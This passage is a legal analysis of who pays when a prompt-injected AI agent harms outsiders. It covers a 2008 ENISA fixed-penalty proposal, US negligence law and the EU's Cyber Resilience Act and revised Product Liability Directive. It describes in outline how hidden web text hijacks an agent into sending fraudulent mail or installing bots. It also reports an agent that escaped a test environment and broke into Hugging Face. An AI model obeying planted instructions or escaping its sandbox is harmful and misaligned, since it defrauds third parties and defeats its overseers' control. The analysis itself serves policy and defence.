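A 2008 report for ENISA, the EU's network security agency, proposed a narrower rule, which Anderson, Böhme and colleagues summarise in *Security Economics and European Policy*. A provider would pay a fixed sum if it left a compromised machine online for too long after being told about it, with three hours as a possible limit. Anderson and colleagues rejected ordinary liability for infected customers because lawsuits are expensive and the loss from any one incident is hard to value. EU law already used fixed payments for airline passengers whose flights were overbooked or cancelled.

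Under this rule, a provider pays only if it ignores a report that a customer's computer is infected. At the time, the best providers removed phishing sites within an hour, while others took days or weeks. Providers also disagreed about whether they should clean up infected machines. In a survey that Anderson and colleagues cite, 41 per cent thought they should, 30 per cent disagreed and 29 per cent were unsure.

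The money would go to the first person to report the machine, or perhaps the first ten. This would encourage reports and prevent one infected computer from leading to a million claims.

### Objections, and what became law

The most common objection was that liable providers would cut off anyone who looked risky, because a provider earns little from one customer and might lose a great deal by keeping that customer online. Lichtman and Posner replied that worms and viruses also drive people off the internet, and less selectively. If higher prices excluded people whose presence benefits others, they preferred a subsidy to weaker liability, much as cities still enforce the health code on restaurants that bring business to their neighbours.

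That reply deals with price better than with false reports. Anderson and colleagues expected malicious users to accuse innocent customers, and companies to demand removals for reasons unrelated to security. They therefore proposed a right to immediate reconnection for any customer who accepted full liability for what the machine did next. This protects a confident business better than a person who doesn't know whether their computer is infected.

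A three-hour limit would also be hard on small providers, because even the smallest of Europe's 40,000 or so internet providers would need someone on duty at night. But small providers already had more reason to act than large ones, since other networks might stop exchanging traffic with a provider that sent too much spam. Large providers were harder to punish this way.

A fixed penalty makes proof of cause less of a problem, because nobody has to show which of thousands of machines caused a particular loss. But it does this by separating the payment from the harm, so the money goes to whoever reports a machine, and the person harmed by that machine may get nothing.

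American law had moved the other way. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 prevents courts from treating an online service as the publisher of information that someone else provides. According to *Rebooting Cybertort Law* (Rustad and Koenig, 2005), courts had by then extended this protection into immunity from all tort liability (liability for wrongs outside a contract). The paper proposed a limited duty to remove or block continuing harm.

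The fixed penalty was the most controversial of the ENISA recommendations among the companies and officials consulted, and it does not appear to have become EU law. Several countries relied instead on voluntary cleanup programmes, which Asghari and colleagues found had disappointing results against Conficker. ENISA also recommended that connected equipment be secure by default and that software makers be liable for flaws they leave unpatched. The EU's two newest laws in this area resemble those proposals, and both put the main burden on the product's maker rather than the network operator.

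### Four possible defendants

Suppose a stranger's hidden text leads an agent to write to its user's mother, as in the experiment by Li and colleagues, and she sends her rent money to a fraudster. The fraudster is liable but has probably disappeared. She could consider four other defendants:

| Possible defendant | What it could have done | Her main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | Limited the agent's permissions, required confirmation, installed updates | May have used the developer's settings, and may be unable to pay |
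| Agent's developer | Provided safer defaults and checks before sending | Can argue that nobody can fully prevent hijacking |
| Model provider | Trained the model to resist, watched for abuse | Supplied only one part and may not have seen the whole task |
| Site that hosted the text | Deleted the text | Often has legal protection for what others post |

In this example the operator is her own child, whom she is unlikely to sue. A stranger who received the same message would not hesitate for that reason, but might have trouble finding the operator.

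The chain from the planted text to the victim's loss runs through several companies' products. *Acting with AI* (2026) contrasts this with a model that only drafts an email, which the user requests, reads and decides whether to send. An agent's causal chain is longer, branches and is partly hidden, which will make it hard for courts to analyse. Herbosch (2025), in *Liability for AI Agents*, notes that many scholars consider existing liability rules inadequate because AI models are opaque and unpredictable. This may be less of an obstacle when an agent has been hijacked. If a log shows the planted text followed by the message the agent was instructed to send, nobody needs to explain the model's inner workings, but the victim will have difficulty getting that log.

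Liability is simpler to assign when there is a single defendant. Penningtons Manches Cooper's *AI liability enters the real world* describes a reported incident from July 2026 in which an OpenAI agent escaped a test environment and broke into the model-sharing site Hugging Face. OpenAI had made the model and was running the agent, and no outsider had directed the agent.

### Negligence in the United States

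Negligence is the default basis for such claims in American law, according to Lawfare, a publication on law and national security. The victim has to show that carelessness by the agent's developer or user caused the harm. Tort law varies between states, so *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems* (2025) bases its analysis on the Restatements, influential summaries of American legal principles.

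Judge Learned Hand's 1947 test treats someone as careless if they skipped a precaution that would have cost less than the expected harm it prevented. The owner in the earlier example fails this test because the precaution would have cost 20 and prevented an expected harm of 205. In a case about a hijacked agent, the parties would argue about which precautions were reasonable. A victim might say the agent should have had to get confirmation before sending an email, which most of the email applications tested by Wu and colleagues did not require. The operator could reply that the lost convenience is part of the precaution's cost.

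Negligence has an advantage when precautions are imperfect, as they are against prompt injection. Suppose the precaution costs 20 but prevents only half the harm. If operators were liable for every hijacking, they would still pay for the other half, and the precaution would be worth buying only if

20 + ½ × (5 + 200*p*) < 5 + 200*p*,

where *p* is the chance of having to pay. This requires *p* to exceed 17.5 per cent. Under negligence, a careful operator owes outsiders nothing, so the condition becomes

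20 + ½ × 5 < 5 + 200*p*,

and 8.75 per cent is enough. The drawback is that the victims of careful operators bear the remaining 100 themselves.

A defendant can also blame the attacker, and English law suggests how a court might treat that argument. In July 2026 the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group of legal experts, published a statement on AI harms. Slaughter and May's *New statement on liability for AI harms* summarises it. The taskforce thought that developers and deployers would seldom be liable when a malicious person misuses their AI, unless the AI is plainly dangerous or the defendant ought to have stopped the misuse. It was readier to find liability when an AI acting autonomously caused foreseeable harm. A hijacked agent involves both misuse and autonomous action, since an attacker supplies the instruction and the agent carries it out unsupervised. Prompt injection is so well known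 that a developer could hardly call it unforeseeable.

American victims may also sue a developer over the product itself. In *Agentic AI Part II*, Frankfurt Kurnit expects courts to ask whether a safer design was feasible and whether the developer disclosed security risks. Plaintiffs suing chatbot companies already argue that the products are defectively designed, partly to avoid Section 230. The mother faces a further obstacle because American courts often refuse to compensate purely financial losses in negligence and product cases.

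In the United States, the site that hosted the planted text is the best protected of the four parties. StopBadware, an organisation that campaigned against malicious software, explained that Section 230 shields hosting companies from liability for most of what customers or malicious users put on their sites. Section 230 does not protect the person who wrote the text. In the EU, hosts are also exempt from liability, but can lose that exemption if they know about illegal content and fail to remove it promptly.

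### The EU's reporting duties

The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) sets security rules for software and connected devices. Most of it applies from 11 December 2027, but since 11 September 2026 manufacturers have had to report severe security incidents and vulnerabilities that attackers are exploiting. This duty also covers products that were already on the market (Jones Day, *EU Cyber Resilience Act 24-Hour Reporting Duties Start September 11, 2026*, 2026).

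A manufacturer must send an early warning within 24 hours of learning of the event and a fuller notification within 72 hours. According to the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* page, the final report is due 14 days after a fix becomes available for a vulnerability, or within a month for an incident. The reports go to a national response team and to ENISA.

The act defines a vulnerability as a "weakness, susceptibility or flaw" that a cyber threat can exploit. This definition seems broad enough to include an agent's tendency to obey injected instructions, though it does not mention them. An incident can be severe if it leads to malicious code running on a user's system, as when an agent installs a bot. The message to the mother is harder to classify because it contains no malicious code. It would count only if the agent had failed to protect "sensitive or important data or functions",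 and sending mail from somebody's account is arguably such a function.

Manufacturers must also inform affected users, who in this case are the operators, but the reporting rules do not require them to inform third parties harmed by the agent. Anyone may report an incident voluntarily. If the incident is severe or involves active exploitation, the response team must inform the manufacturer without undue delay. If the product was covered, someone in Benjamin Flesch's position would therefore have an official way to reach a company that had not responded, although the team may deal with compulsory reports first.

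The act does not cover every agent. It covers a cloud service only if a product needs the service to function and the product's manufacturer developed it or had it developed. If an agent program connects to another company's model, the act may not cover that model service. A service that people use only through a website may instead fall under a separate EU law on network security. The act also excludes open-source software that its makers do not monetise, though it places lighter duties on organisations that support open-source software intended for commercial use.

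### The revised Product Liability Directive

The European Union's main law on compensation for defective products is changing this month. *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) covers products that reach the market or enter service after 8 December 2026. Older products remain under the 1985 rules, though a substantial software update after that date can bring them under the new ones.

The European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) makes manufacturers liable without proof of carelessness. Its introductory paragraphs confirm that software is a product even when customers use it over the internet, and that providers of AI systems count as manufacturers. A victim can claim from the agent's maker and, if a defective model is one of the agent's components, from the model's maker too. An ordinary operator is not a manufacturer, but a company that builds an agent for its own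 business may be.

Several of the rules would help the victim of a hijacked agent:

- A manufacturer's liability does not shrink because a third party, such as an attacker exploiting a security flaw, also contributed to the damage.
- Once a claim is plausible, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, which could include the agent's log.
- If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the victim has to show only that a defect or its causal role is likely. The manufacturer can then try to rebut this.
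- A warning does not make an unsafe product safe, and contract terms cannot remove liability.

The victim still has to prove that the agent was defective, meaning less safe than the public can reasonably expect. A developer might argue that no agent resists every planted instruction and that one successful attack proves little. It could also use a defence for defects that nobody could have discovered with the scientific knowledge of the time. That would probably fail, because prompt injection is well known and the defence does not cover a discoverable defect just because nobody can fix it.

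The bigger limitation is the list of victims and losses. Only natural persons can claim, and only for certain kinds of damage. If a defective agent caused the following losses, the results would probably be:

| Loss to an outsider | Covered? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The mother's rent money | No | Purely financial loss |
| A family's photos, deleted from a home computer | Yes, if recovery costs money | Destruction of private data |
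| A freelancer's files, used partly for work | No | Data with a professional use |
| A company's sales while its website is down | No | The victim is not a natural person |
| Private letters published online | No | A privacy breach alone does not qualify |
| Serious depression after a false accusation | Possibly | Medically recognised psychological harm |

The directive therefore mostly doesn't cover fraud and traffic floods, two of the main uses criminals would have for hijacked agents. Victims can still sue under other national laws, but they would often have to prove fault.

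Open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity is also exempt. This could leave someone harmed by an OpenClaw agent without a manufacturer to sue, unless a company had built the software into a commercial product or supplied it commercially. If a manufacturer supplied a security update and the operator never installed it, the manufacturer is not responsible for the missing update, and the person harmed has to pursue the operator.

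### A few large providers or many operators

Protection at the provider is often cheaper. If 100,000 operators each had to spend 20 on their agents, they would spend 2 million in total. Building the same protection into the provider's service might take only 300,000, and nobody would have to persuade 100,000 people to act. Lichtman and Posner argued for holding internet providers liable partly because of the control those providers have, and AI providers have considerably more.

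They also warned courts not to excuse a company that had made itself unable to control wrongdoers. One of their examples was taxi firms that turn each cab into a separate company. An AI provider that deliberately kept no logs, or left out any way to pause an agent, would deserve the same suspicion. A provider that stores little to protect its customers' privacy has a better excuse, and a court would need to distinguish between the two.

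Operators know things providers don't, such as whether an agent needs to write to strangers or make payments. If only providers were liable, operators would have less reason to restrict these permissions, and providers might block them for everyone. A sensible division would make providers responsible for safe defaults, records and quick responses to reports, and operators responsible for permissions, updates and cleaning their own machines.

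The fixed penalty from 2008 would suit the provider's share of the liability. A provider would pay it for leaving a hijacked agent running more than a few hours after a well-founded report. But the reward for reporting would need to change, because anyone can plant instructions on a web page, and a dishonest person could hijack agents, report them and collect the money. Paying the money to the victims or a public fund instead would remove that temptation. The right to reconnection could also carry over, so that an operator who insists on restarting a paused agent accepts liability for what the agent does.

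Insurance could spread the cost among operators, but their risks are correlated. One planted text might hijack thousands of agents that use the same model, and all the claims would arrive together. Lichtman and Posner noted that insurers refused to offer much cover against viruses and worms for this reason.

Duties on providers don't cover agents that run entirely on local models, and duties on operators are useless when nobody can identify the operator. *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (Haykel, 2025) discusses no-fault compensation as an alternative to ordinary liability, alongside immunity for companies that accept audits and disclose how their systems work. A no-fault fund could repay a fraud victim without a lawsuit. It would give developers and operators a reason to prevent further fraud only if their contributions rose with the harm their agents caused, and calculating those contributions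 would require tracing each loss back to an agent.
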